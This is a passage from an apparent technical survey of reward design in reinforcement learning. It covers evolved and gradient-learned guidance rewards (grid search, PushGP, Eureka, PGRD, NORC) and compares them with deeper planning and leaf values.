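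Under the best reward, the agent spends the same period learning to find, reach and open the boxes. When food appears, it only has to learn to eat in a place it already visits. The scores over time fit this explanation. With the best reward, the number of meals rises almost linearly from step 10,000, whereas with the objective-based reward the rate of eating starts low and increases as the agent learns.

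As Singh and colleagues expected, the reward reflects what all six worlds have in common, that food comes from opening boxes, while the agent learns where the boxes are.

A potential-based bonus fades as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues note that it would therefore help here only if it lasted long enough to keep the agent opening boxes until the second half.

The best reward also made the agent run back and forth between the two boxes, while agents with the objective-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. A box takes ten steps on average to close, and the average trip between boxes is shorter than that. Some other rewards kept both boxes open more of the time, but agents with those rewards ate less.

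Singh and colleagues chose the closing probability so that running between boxes would be worthwhile. They also set the grid of rewards by hand after working with this world. The experiment therefore can't show how often such a reward would help in worlds that weren't designed to make it useful.

The best objective-based reward with exactly zero for hunger did much worse, presumably because it doesn't produce the early exploration that slightly negative rewards do. The table uses a more demanding comparison, in which the objective-based reward can also be negative.

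### Evolving a reward as a program

Singh and colleagues were not trying to search efficiently, and grid search becomes impractical once the reward depends on more than a few things. Their other test world, Hungry-Thirsty, shows how quickly this happens. It uses the same 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scores a point for each step on which it isn't hungry, but none for drinking. It can't eat while it is thirsty, and after drinking it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step.

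A reward that depends on hunger and thirst needs four values, and Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of them over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, 1.0 for being thirsty only and 0.5 for neither. Every reward that beat the best objective-based one punished thirst, but the score depended heavily on the size of the penalty and peaked at 0.04. Agents penalized too heavily for thirst drank when they should have been eating.

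If the reward could also depend on the agent's position, it would need 4 × 36 = 144 numbers. With ten possible values for each number, the grid would contain 10¹⁴⁴ rewards. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed searching over short programs instead. A program calculates the reward from the state variables, so a simple rule stays short even when it covers many states.

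This is *genetic programming*, evolutionary search in which the candidates are programs. Niekum used PushGP, which evolves programs in a language called Push. Spector, in *Genetic Programming with Push*, describes it as a language for programs that evolve. Its instructions take their inputs from stacks, one for each type of data, and put their results back there. For example, let *thirsty* be 1 if the agent is thirsty and 0 otherwise, and consider the program

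`−0.04  thirsty  ×  −0.01  +`

The first two items put numbers on the stack, and × replaces them with their product. Then −0.01 goes on the stack, and + adds it to the product. The result is −0.05 for a thirsty agent and −0.01 otherwise, the same values that the exhaustive search found for a hungry agent.

Mutation might change −0.04 to −0.037, or replace *thirsty* with the agent's horizontal position. Crossover might insert a piece of another program. In most programming languages, such random edits would usually break the program. In Push, an instruction with too few inputs on its stack does nothing, so almost any sequence of instructions runs, and the search wastes little time on broken candidates.

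Given hunger and thirst as inputs, PushGP found a better reward than the exhaustive search did, because it could choose values between grid points. It did slightly better still when it also received the agent's two coordinates. The larger search space slowed it down at first, but it overtook the two-input search after about the tenth generation.

Niekum also added two or four useless inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4. Progress slowed relatively little, so the search could evidently ignore them. This matters for a designer who doesn't know in advance what the reward should depend on. But these were early results in one small world, and Niekum didn't compare the two methods using the same amount of computation.

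In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) identify three situations in which searching for a reward should be particularly useful: when the agent may face any of several environments, when the environment changes during its life, and when its life is short. Langdon comments in his genetic programming bibliography that the improvement seems slight in the unchanging world and larger in the changing and short-lived cases. The account of agent limits would predict this, because a Q-learner with plenty of time in a fixed world can learn to drink before eating without help.

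In *Learning To Win, Lose And Cooperate Through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszynski, Hofmann and Wang (2021) used the same approach to evolve reward signals for different objectives in the video game Pong. With no reward specified in advance, their agents learned to win, lose or cooperate, depending on the goal the search was optimising.

### Language models that write reward code

Random edits to a program are usually harmful, and a genetic search has to run a whole lifetime to test each one. In 2023, Ma and colleagues replaced the random edits with a language model, GPT-4, in a system called Eureka. GPT-4 receives a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, without the reward, and writes several candidate rewards in Python. The system trains an agent with each candidate and scores the result on the task. It then gives the best candidate back to GPT-4 with a report on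 how training went, and GPT-4 writes the next set.

The overall loop is the same as in the pseudocode, and Ma and colleagues take their definition of the problem from Singh and colleagues, but their system produces new candidates differently. GPT-4 can read in the simulator's code that a variable holds the distance to a door handle, and use that variable in the first round. Along with the score, it receives the value of each term of the reward at several points during training, so it can identify a term that never changed or one so large that it outweighed the rest. When Ma and colleagues reported only the task score, results fell by more than a quarter on average.

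Eureka's rewards did better than rewards written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot. The average improvement was 52 per cent on a normalised score. The zero point of that score was the performance of an agent trained directly on the objective, so the experiment also compares Eureka's rewards with the objective itself, which is the comparison that matters for the optimal rewards problem.

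For each task, Eureka ran five separate searches of five rounds, with 16 candidates per round, for a total of 400 training runs. The boxes experiment used 10.8 million lifetimes, but training a neural network to control a simulated robot takes much more computation per run. The human rewards came with the benchmark tasks, and the people who designed them may not have tried hundreds of alternatives. The result therefore shows that the whole procedure can beat an existing expert reward, but not that GPT-4 would beat an expert who had the same number of training runs to learn from.

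### Evolution without a fixed objective

Elfwing and colleagues' 2008 search, the boxes experiment, Niekum's programs and Eureka all score candidate rewards on a fixed objective, so they are approximate methods for the optimal rewards problem, although Elfwing and colleagues consider only potential-based rewards. Ackley and Littman's program had no such objective and did not rank its organisms, which lived or died.

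Several later systems also leave out the ranking. In Elfwing's thesis, each small robot carried a population of virtual agents that took turns controlling it. An agent could reproduce only by exchanging genes with an agent controlling another robot, and its chance of success depended on its "health" at that moment. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya used this kind of selection to evolve reward functions along with the learners' other settings.

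Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, ran a similar process on a larger scale in simulation. Their agents move around a flat world looking for food. Eating adds energy, while moving and simply staying alive use it up. An agent with more energy is more likely to have a child and less likely to die, and the risk of death also rises with age. Each agent learns by reinforcement learning from the reward

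$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\, n_t + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a_t|$$

where n_t is the number of pieces of food it has just eaten and |a_t| is the strength of its movement. A child inherits its parent's two weights with small random changes and an occasional large one. It doesn't inherit what the parent has learned, so it starts life with a random policy.

The simulation began with 50 agents and weights close to zero, and ran for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. This took 10 to 12 hours on one graphics processor. In all five runs, agents evolved a positive reward for food, with most weights above 4. The weight on movement became slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy by discouraging movement, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for movement may help newborn agents, which have to explore before they have ever eaten, even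 though it makes experienced agents waste energy. If so, it is another reward that compensates for a limitation, though it persists after the agent has outgrown that limitation.

The availability of food also affected which rewards evolved. When Kanagawa and Doya put the same food supply into a smaller world, the average lifetime rose from 6,310 steps to 120,668, and the weights hardly evolved because agents could do well with almost any reward. When the food moved from corner to corner, survival was about as hard as in the original world, but the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

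Even if F is the number of children an agent has, this process has no fixed J(r) to maximise. The agents compete for food and space, so the number of children a given reward leads to depends on the other agents' rewards, which keep changing. The final weights are those that survived in one particular history, and the two outcomes for movement show that different weights may survive in another.

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, deliberately departs further from the optimal rewards problem. He argues that no one can define a unique measure of success for an animal in an ecosystem, and that a permanent objective chosen by the modeller might not suit new conditions. He contrasts his approach with earlier work by Faust and colleagues, who used an explicit measure of success to evolve rewards.

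Bailey's creatures, called Ents, eat plants, reproduce in pairs and exchange goods. Their reward is a weighted sum of seven terms, including food eaten, offspring produced and pain. A child inherits its mother's weights, along with a record of how much reward to expect from each term by a given age. When an Ent becomes a mother, she compares her own experience with this record. If she has earned more than expected from a term, her child gets a slightly higher weight and a higher expectation for that term. If she has earned less, both go down. Only the weight for pain is fixed, as a reference point for the others.

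In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, the weights change randomly and selection then filters the changes. Bailey's rule, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), changes the weights in the direction of what the mother did. Because only Ents that reproduce pass anything on, he compares the effect to a majority vote among successful parents.

In the main test, the Ents began with a reward for collecting coins that were of no use to them. Bailey then raised the supply from 10 coins every ten seconds to 107 or 150, so that an Ent that kept collecting them would neglect eating and mating. To survive, the population had to stop finding coins rewarding. It isn't obvious that the rule would achieve this, because more coins on the ground mean that many mothers will have collected more than they expected, which pushes the weight on coins up. The weight can fall only if the Ents that collect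 fewer coins become mothers often enough to offset this.

Bailey ran the test with six combinations of learning, genetic evolution and reward updating switched on, to separate the effect of the updating from that of ordinary adaptation. Populations with RULE abandoned the harmful habit. In other experiments, they also increased beneficial behaviour and responded appropriately to items they had never encountered.

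Bailey judged the populations by whether they survived, but RULE never used that judgement to choose a reward. He says he isn't looking for the reward that maximises a stated measure of success. If a designer does have such a measure, RULE doesn't guarantee that the weights will move towards it, because the Ents' rewards follow whatever behaviour leads to offspring.

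## Gradient ascent through a planning agent

A black-box search doesn't use what the designer knows about how the agent turns a reward into actions. If the agent is a planner, the designer knows exactly how it calculates its actions, and so can work out how a small change in the reward would change the agent's choices.

In 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis used this fact to build Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), described in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. PGRD adjusts the guidance reward after every step the agent takes. To their knowledge, it was the first method to improve a reward within a single lifetime. It builds on *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward. Usually the parameters belong to a table or neural network that scores the actions. In a planning agent, the planner computes the scores from the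 reward, so the reward's weights can serve as the policy's parameters.

### The algorithm

The agent has a model T, where T(o′ | o, a) is the probability that observation o′ will follow if the agent takes action a after observing o. The model may be wrong. The guidance reward is a weighted sum of features, R(i, o, a) = w · φ(i, o, a), where w is the list of weights and φ the list of features. The internal state i is whatever the agent remembers, such as when it last visited each place.

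```
start with weights w, an empty trace z = 0 and internal state i
at every step:
  1. plan to depth d; get Q(a) and its gradient ∇Q(a) for each action
  2. choose action a with probability μ(a)
  3. act; receive objective reward r and the next observation
  4. z ← ξz + ∇log μ(a)
  5. w ← w + α(rz − λw)
  6. update the internal state i
```

In line 1, the agent scores each action by planning with its own model and guidance reward:

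$$Q_0(o,a) = R(i,o,a), \qquad Q_d(o,a) = R(i,o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\, \max_b Q_{d-1}(o',b)$$

Sorg and colleagues count depth differently here. At depth 0 the agent still considers the reward for its next action, which counted as depth 1 in their earlier experiment and in the line example. The internal state and the weights stay fixed during planning, so if a plan visits the same place twice, that place counts as equally novel both times.

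Line 2 turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* rule:

$$\mu(a) = \frac{e^{\tau Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\tau Q(b)}}$$

With a large τ, the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest score. Some randomness is necessary because, if the agent always took that action, a slight change in the reward would not affect its behavior unless it put another action first, so there would be no gradient to follow.

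The number r in line 3 is the objective reward. It affects behaviour only through line 5, unless it is also one of the features, in which case the agent plans with it too.

Line 4 updates the *eligibility trace*, a fading record of how the weights could change to make the agent's recent actions more likely. The constant ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record fades. In line 5, a positive objective reward moves the weights in the direction of the trace. The learning rate α sets the size of the move, and λ shrinks the weights slightly towards zero so they can't grow without limit. Line 6 records what just happened.

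### The two gradients

Let J(w) be the average objective reward per step. The weights w affect J only by changing the policy, so the gradient of J has two factors, the effect of the policy on J and the effect of the weights on the policy.

For the first part, consider a single decision in which action a earns objective reward r(a). Then J is the sum of μ(a)r(a) over the actions, and

$$\nabla J = \sum_a r(a)\, \nabla \mu(a) = \sum_a \mu(a)\, r(a)\, \frac{\nabla \mu(a)}{\mu(a)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r\, \nabla \log \mu(a) \,\right]$$

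Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(a) turns the sum into an average over the actions the agent takes, so the agent can estimate it by acting. This method estimates the whole gradient from one run, whereas changing each weight in turn and simulating the result takes at least one extra simulation per weight. Baxter and Bartlett (2001) trace the method to the 1960s in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*.

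The method extends to a sequence of decisions because the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on w, so they disappear from the gradient, and the agent doesn't need to know them. This leaves the sum of ∇log μ(a) over past actions, and each reward multiplies the sum up to that point.

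If the agent ran forever, this sum would keep growing, and so would the noise in the estimate. The trace therefore discounts old actions at a rate set by ξ. This biases the estimate, because the method gives too little credit to actions whose benefits come much later. The companion paper *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver, 2001) reports that the bias is proportional to 1 − ξ and the variance to 1/(1 − ξ)². Raising ξ from 0.9 to 0.99 thus divides the bias by 10 and multiplies the variance by 100.

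The second part starts from the logarithm of the softmax rule:

$$\log \mu(a) = \tau Q(a) - \log \sum_b e^{\tau Q(b)}$$

The gradient of the last term is τ times the average of ∇Q(b), with each action weighted by its probability. This gives

$$\nabla \log \mu(a) = \tau \Big[ \nabla Q(a) - \sum_b \mu(b)\, \nabla Q(b) \Big]$$

The agent's choice depends only on differences between the actions' scores. If increasing a weight raises every action's score by the same amount, the choice stays the same and that weight's component of the gradient is zero.

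The remaining piece is ∇Q. Sorg and colleagues took it from Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, a paper first presented in 2007. Neu and Szepesvári were looking for a reward whose policy would match an expert's, and needed the same derivative. A small change in w changes a maximum at the rate of whichever action currently attains it, so the planning equation becomes

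$$\nabla Q_d(o,a) = \phi(i,o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\, \nabla Q_{d-1}(o',b^*)$$

where b\* is the best action at o′ and ∇Q₀ = φ. This is the planning recursion again with features in place of rewards. Its result is the discounted total of each feature that the agent expects to meet if it takes action a and then follows its plan. The agent can compute Q and ∇Q in the same pass.

The formula is ambiguous when two actions tie for best, because the slope then depends on which one the planner picks. Neu and Szepesvári proved that such ties occur only on a set of weights of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never produce one. They also proved that any choice among the tied actions gives a valid subgradient, a generalised slope. Li, Sui and Burdick (2017), in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem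 by replacing the planning equation with differentiable approximations.

### One update on the line

The earlier example of a line of four positions, with food at position 3, shows what an update does. Under that example's guidance reward (0.4 at position 1, 0.8 at position 2 and 1 for food), an agent that looked more than one step ahead would wait at position 2.

Suppose the agent looks two steps ahead (d = 1), with γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, and is at position 2. Going right earns 1 for the food and returns it to position 0, from where it can move to position 1 for another 0.4. The score is 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.36, and the gradient is (0.9, 0, 1), in the order position 1, position 2, food. The other actions work out in the same way:

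| Action at position 2 | Q | ∇Q | Probability | Q after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.12 | (1, 0.9, 0) | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| Stay | 1.70 | (0, 1, 0.9) | 0.44 | 1.50 |
| Right (eat) | 1.36 | (0.9, 0, 1) | 0.31 | 1.67 |

Staying has the highest score, but the agent happens to go right and eats, so r = 1. The average gradient, weighted by the probabilities, is (0.53, 0.66, 0.71). Subtracting it from the gradient for going right gives

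$$\nabla \log \mu(\text{right}) = (0.37,\ -0.66,\ 0.29)$$

If the trace was empty, it now equals this vector. With λ = 0 and a large learning rate of 0.5, the weights change from (0.4, 0.8, 1) to (0.59, 0.47, 1.15). The probability of eating rises from 31 to 41 per cent, and eating now has the highest score. Going right still has the highest score at positions 0 and 1. This single update removed the incentive to wait, because waiting earns the reward for position 2 and the action that led to food did not.

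A single update is also very noisy. If the agent had stayed, it would have received r = 0, and the weights would not have changed. Over many steps, the method depends on good actions being followed by more objective reward on average than bad ones.

### What the convergence theorem promises

At depth 0, PGRD reduces to OLPOMDP, an ordinary policy gradient method. The agent doesn't use its model, the score of an action is its guidance reward, and the gradient of that score is the list of features. The reward is then a table or formula of preferences among actions. Because of this link to OLPOMDP, Sorg and colleagues could extend an existing convergence proof for that method to deeper planning.

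The theorem requires finite sets of states, observations and actions, a fixed model, and a reward whose gradient is bounded. For each choice of weights, the environment and the agent's internal state must together settle into the same long-run pattern wherever they start. This excludes environments where an early mistake is permanent. The algorithm must also never reach weights at which the gradient of the agent's policy is undefined, although Sorg and colleagues think this condition is stronger than necessary.

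The learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with α = 1/t at step t. The weights can then travel any distance, but the noise eventually dies away. If also λ > 0, the weights converge with probability 1 to the set of stable equilibrium points of

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \tilde{\nabla} J(w) - \lambda w$$

where ∇̃J is the biased gradient that the fading trace estimates. Such a point is typically near a local optimum of J, where no small change in the weights helps. A much better reward may exist elsewhere, and the theorem doesn't say how long convergence takes. It also doesn't guarantee that the final reward will beat the initial one. Baxter and colleagues note that a small step is sure to help if the estimated direction is within 90 degrees of the true gradient, but a low ξ can violate this.

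The theorem is a reason to expect the method to work, but it doesn't cover the experiments, which depart from its conditions. They use a constant learning rate and λ = 0, with hard limits on the weights instead, and in two of them the agent learns its model as it goes. Constant rates are a practical choice, because learning was intolerably slow when Baxter and colleagues tried decreasing rates on a problem with three states. Most of the experiments also start with the objective reward, under which a shallow planner predicts zero for every action when food is out of range, so all its actions tie.

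### Cancelling a wrong model

A reward can make a planning agent follow any fixed policy, as Sorg's reply about dictated actions showed. Sorg and colleagues also proved that it can give the agent any set of scores, however bad the model. Choose any table of scores C(o, a), one for each observation and action, and set the guidance reward to

$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\, \max_{a'} C(o',a')$$

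Moving the last term to the other side gives the equation that defines optimal values for an agent with model T and reward R. Its solution is C, so an agent that plans without a depth limit gets exactly these scores. They say the extension to limited depth is straightforward.

The reward subtracts the future value the model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts food behind a wall, which adds 0.9 to the score for walking into it, the reward for that action is 0.9 lower. Since C can be any table, the planning agent can have the same policies as a depth-0 agent, including random ones.

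This shows that a suitable reward exists, but PGRD still has to find it. The reward needs an entry for every pair of observation and action, and it has to change if the model does. The planner contributes nothing in this construction, because the reward cancels its predictions. A table over observations also can't supply relevant information that the agent doesn't observe.

Control engineering has a parallel result. In *model predictive control*, a controller uses a model to plan a limited number of steps ahead, minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward. It carries out the first action and then plans again. *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) contains a proof that changing the cost of each step can make such a controller optimal despite errors in its model. The proof uses the true optimal value function as the cost at the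 end of the plan, and doesn't hold if this function is discontinuous or undefined. Designers don't normally know the function, so the paper uses reinforcement learning to adjust an approximate cost. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes policy gradients and Q-learning as two ways to tune these costs, and notes that direct search tends to scale poorly with the number of parameters.

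Hard constraints in these controllers can bias the gradient estimates in some methods. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists work from 2021 on planners with such constraints. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) applies the general idea to walking robots, learning the model along with the costs. During training, the method adds up costs along recorded or simulated paths, so, unlike PGRD, it doesn't have to solve the planning problem at every update.

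### A table or a few features

Sorg and colleagues first tested PGRD on the bird that looks for worms in three corridors. Each move now had a one-in-ten chance of failing and sending the bird in a random direction. The bird could see the worm and learned a correct model from experience. Planning at depth 6, it could look far enough ahead to find food from anywhere, so only shallower planners needed help.

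They compared two reward spaces. One was a table with a separate weight for each observation and action, 324 in all. The other had four features: the objective reward, a constant, an inverse-recency feature for the bird's location, and another for the action it took there. Sorg expected only the location feature to be useful and included the action feature to see whether PGRD would ignore it.

Each agent started with the objective reward and lived for 5,000 steps. The researchers averaged the results of 130 trials and compared each agent with one that kept the objective reward but still learned the model. At every planning depth below 6, the agents that learned their reward ate significantly more worms per step. Deeper planning also helped, with or without reward learning.

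The table allowed agents at every depth to approach the optimum. With the four features, agents at depths 0 to 2 levelled off below it, but those at depths 3 to 5 reached near-optimal behaviour faster than with the table. This is probably because the table's value for each situation has to be learned separately, whereas changing the single weight on recency changes the bird's behaviour everywhere. However, more experience won't help if the features don't include what the agent needs.

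Location recency, the useful feature, also helps only if the bird plans ahead. It describes where the bird is now, so at depth 0 it adds the same amount to every action and can't affect the choice. At depth 1 or more, the bird can compare the places its actions lead to. This helps explain why the depth-0 agent did badly with the four features, although it did well with the table.

PGRD uses plain gradients, so even sensible features can cause trouble if their scales differ. Multiplying a feature by 10 makes its part of the gradient 10 times as large, and each change in its weight then has 10 times the effect on the reward. Neu and Szepesvári corrected for this with *natural gradients*, which measure a step by how much it changes the policy. In their tests on matching an expert, mixing and rescaling the features slowed learning with plain gradients but had little effect with natural ones.

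For each depth, the researchers also tried many learning rates and six values of ξ, and reported the best combination. PGRD improves the reward within one lifetime, but the researchers used many other lifetimes to choose these settings. A designer with only one lifetime would have to guess them.

### Wrong models and hidden food

In the second experiment, the bird could see the worm, but its fixed model left out the walls between the corridors. Sorg and colleagues used the table because it is rich enough to cancel the model's errors. They started with small random weights because the bird explored very poorly when it used the objective reward with this model.

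Over 36 trials, agents at all depths eventually reached the optimum, but learning took more than ten times as long as in the first experiment. Sorg and colleagues attribute the delay to the model. However, the starting weights also differed, and only they can explain any delay at depth 0, where the agent doesn't use its model. It is more informative to compare depths within the experiment, where deeper planners learned more slowly and the depth-0 agent learned fastest. A reward can make up for a bad model, but here the agent would have learned faster without using the model.

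The third experiment again used hidden food and a learned model that predicted a worm at the end of every corridor. Over 260 trials with the four features, PGRD improved the score only slightly at depth 0 but substantially at greater depths.

Here a bad model was useful once the reward had changed, whereas in the second experiment it only hindered the agent. The hidden-food model is wrong only about where the worm is, and the recency reward compensates for that. The model is still right about how the bird moves, so planning can take the bird to places it hasn't checked recently. According to Sorg's dissertation, the table did poorly in this world because its rewards depend only on what the bird sees now.

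### Acrobot

The fourth experiment used Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a line. The designer received a reward of 1 each time the arm succeeded, and the arm then returned to rest. The agent had a perfect model but couldn't plan far enough ahead to find the best action. The guidance reward could use the objective reward, as well as the joint angles, their speeds and the height of the tip, which had separate weights for each action.

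Over 80 trials of 50,000 steps each, reward learning improved the score at both depths tested, 0 and 6. The depth-6 agent did best, so planning led to a higher score than an ordinary policy gradient method with the same features reached in that time. This agent planned with a perfect model. Planning can slow learning when the model is poor, as it did in the earlier test with the wall-less model.

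Later work suggests another benefit of depth. *SoftTreeMax* (2022) describes a policy that scores actions by looking ahead through a tree of possible futures and, like PGRD, becomes an ordinary softmax policy at depth 0. *Policy Gradient with Tree Expansion* (2023) proves that the variance of this policy's gradient falls exponentially with planning depth. In simulation, the variance fell by a factor of about a thousand. On Atari games, the method scored up to five times as high as a distributed version of PPO, a standard policy gradient method, in less running time. But SoftTreeMax learns the scores at the ends of its plans and leaves the rewards along the way unchanged, so these results support planning within a policy gradient method more than learning a guidance reward.

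## Reward learning against deeper planning and learned evaluations

Most of the PGRD experiments compared agents that planned to the same depth, with and without reward learning. But computing the gradient takes time at every step, and a designer could use that time for deeper planning instead. In the three-corridor world, a bird that sees the worm and plans far enough ahead doesn't need a different reward.

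### Weak and strong mitigation

Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, distinguish two ways a guidance reward can help. *Weak mitigation* means that some guidance reward gives a particular agent a higher expected score than the objective reward does, ignoring the computation needed to find it. *Strong mitigation* means that an agent that learns its reward outscores the best agent with the objective reward when both are limited to the same total computation, including any used to learn the reward.

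Suppose the agent has 10 milliseconds for each decision. Planning four steps ahead takes 3 milliseconds, planning five steps ahead takes 9, and learning a reward doubles either time. The time limit allows a depth-5 planner with the objective reward, or a depth-4 planner that learns its reward. At depth 4, the agent scores 40 with the objective reward and 65 with the best guidance reward, so there is weak mitigation. An agent that has to learn this reward as it acts will score less, say 60, because it starts with a worse one. If the depth-5 planner scores 50, the learning agent beats it, so there is strong mitigation. If the depth-5 planner scores 70, the designer should keep the objective reward and plan more deeply.

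In general, let θ be the planner's settings, such as its depth, and τ the limit on time per decision. Let J(θ) be the expected score of the planner with the objective reward, and J(C, θ) its expected score with a reward learner C. Strong mitigation holds at τ if

$$\max_{\theta:\ \text{time}(C,\theta)\,\le\,\tau} J(C,\theta) \;>\; \max_{\theta:\ \text{time}(\theta)\,\le\,\tau} J(\theta)$$

Each side of the inequality uses the best settings its computational budget allows, so whether the inequality holds may depend on the budget. Bratman and colleagues note that weak mitigation may still be enough if the designer will use the reward for long enough to justify the computation needed to find it.

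### A critic that sets the actor's reward

To test for strong mitigation, Bratman and colleagues designed Nested Optimal Reward and Control (NORC), which splits the agent into an *actor* and a *critic*. The actor is an ordinary planner or learner. The critic observes the environment, the actor's internal state and the objective reward, and chooses the actor's guidance reward. The actor then chooses an action.

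The critic is itself a reinforcement learning agent. Its reward is the objective reward, its actions are reward functions, and its environment includes the actor. The simplest critic treats the candidate rewards like slot machines, trying each one and returning to those that produce the most objective reward. But a slot machine's payout doesn't depend on which machine was played before, whereas each guidance reward starts from wherever the previous one left the actor. The critic therefore has to keep each reward for a while before evaluating it, and the time needed is unknown.

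An algorithm called AtEase searches for a suitable length of time while it runs. If the actor's average score settles within a finite time under every candidate reward, the nested agent will very probably come close to the score of the same actor with the best candidate. The number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the settling time. However, the guarantee compares actors with the same planning settings, so it doesn't cover a deeper planner that uses the critic's share of the computing time.

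PGRD can also serve as the critic if the reward has continuously adjustable weights. A Q-learning critic can choose a different reward in each state.

### Where the plain planner catches up

The smallest test world is a 15-square version of the three-corridor world. The worm is worth 1, and every corridor end has permanent food worth 0.01. The planner searches every course of action to a depth of 3 to 11. The critic can add an inverse-recency feature, a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the distance to the worm.

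For larger worlds, Bratman and colleagues used UCT, a planner that simulates a limited number of trajectories from the current state. At state s and depth d of a simulation, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a,d) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s,d)}{n(s,a,d)}}$$

Q is the average return from earlier simulations that took action a in state s at depth d, n(s, d) counts simulated visits to the state at that depth, and n(s, a, d) counts the visits in which UCT chose a. The second term favours actions that UCT has rarely simulated. The tests used depths of 5 to 35 and between 50 and 1,000 trajectories.

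| World | Time per decision at which reward learning did better |
|---|---|
| Small corridors, complete search | Below about 0.22 ms |
| Larger corridors with pits, correct model given | Below about 8 ms |
| Larger corridors with pits, model learned | At every setting tested |
| Corridors joined by dark rooms, wrong model given | Below about 2 ms (PGRD critic) |
| Corridors joined by dark rooms, wrong model learned | At every setting tested |
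| Taxi, model given | Below about 4 ms (Q-learning critic) |
| Taxi, model learned | Q-learning critic did poorly |

These scores include the period when the critic was still learning. In the small world, the plain planner catches up because it acts optimally at depth 11. This comparison slightly favors reward learning, since the distance feature guides the critic's actor, while the plain planner has to search for the worm. In the larger corridor worlds, a model-error feature replaced distance, and reward learning still did better at short time limits.

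When the agent had to learn its model, the plain UCT planner never matched the agent with learned rewards in the corridor worlds. Bratman and colleagues attribute this partly to exploration, because the learned rewards kept sending the agent to places it had not modelled well, where it could gather information that more planning can't supply.

In Taxi, a simulated driver collects a passenger at one of four places and delivers them to another. No single reward in the set helped much over the whole trip, so AtEase did badly. The Q-learning critic could switch rewards during the trip, in effect giving the actor one subgoal at a time. With a learned model, the actor's behaviour kept changing, which may have misled this critic.

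The largest test was the game Othello, on boards of 36 and 64 squares. The reward was a weighted sum of the pieces on the board, with a separate weight for each square. Learning could nearly double the time per decision at the same planning settings, but over trials of 30,000 games, the reward learner scored higher than a plain planner that took the same time per decision. Both played against one fixed UCT opponent, so the learned reward may have depended on that opponent's weaknesses.

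The reward learner also uses experience from earlier Othello games, which the plain planner does not. Some of the reward learner's advantage may therefore come from learning about the game in general, which can be done without learning a reward.

### Values at the leaves

Another remedy for shallow search, long used in game programs, is to estimate the value of the positions where the search stops, the *leaves* of the search tree. Shannon proposed this for chess programs in 1950. These estimates affect the agent's preferences in the same way as potential-based shaping, so a reward can reproduce the effect of any leaf values.

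Sorg and colleagues proved that the reverse is false. Suppose two plans lead from square A to square C in two steps, one through B and the other through D, and neither earns any objective reward. A leaf value depends only on where a plan ends, so it adds the same amount to both and the planner remains indifferent. A guidance reward can also depend on the path, so it can break the tie by adding a bonus for entering B but not D.

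This freedom doesn't help a planner whose only fault is limited depth, since shaping can already correct that. But planners for large problems also make errors higher in the tree. Sparse Sampling, for example, samples only a few outcomes of each action, so its estimates are noisy. Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates gives a result that is too high on average. If two actions are each worth 0 and each estimate is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the higher estimate averages 0.5. Deeper planning repeats this error at every level.

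UCT also suffers from what Sorg and colleagues call *search-control bias*. Its early simulations take poor actions, and their returns stay in the averages. A route beside a pit may look bad because many simulations fell in, even though the agent would avoid the pit. A reward along the safe route can steer the simulations, whereas a leaf value can only adjust their returns when they end.

Sorg and colleagues tested this in Marble Maze, a five-by-five grid with eight pits that send the agent back to the start. They used PGRD to learn both general rewards and leaf values. With general rewards, Sparse Sampling and UCT came close to optimal behaviour at every depth tested. Learned leaf values did worse, and both they and the exact optimal values helped less as planning depth increased. With exact leaf values, Sparse Sampling did better planning one step ahead than three.

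At depth 5, UCT also did better with leaf values that PGRD had learned for it than with the exact values, so the best leaf values, like the best reward, depend on the agent. The comparison still gives general rewards one advantage, because their table has an entry for every combination of state, action and next state, while the leaf values have only one per state.

In Othello, Sorg removed this difference by giving both methods the same 64 features. The agents simulated 100 trajectories per move. When the agents looked 2 moves ahead, the learned rewards did no better than leaf values. At 16 moves, the learned rewards beat every leaf value, including one learned from a million games of self-play. At 32 moves, the best reward and the best leaf value did not differ significantly in performance.

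Sorg expected no advantage at a depth of 2 moves, because such short simulations have little search-control bias. He suggests that at 32 moves the bias was too strong for the rewards to overcome with only 100 simulations. He expected the advantage to return with more simulations but did not test this. The results support using path-dependent rewards at intermediate depths, but not as a general replacement for leaf values.

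### Reward bonuses for Atari games

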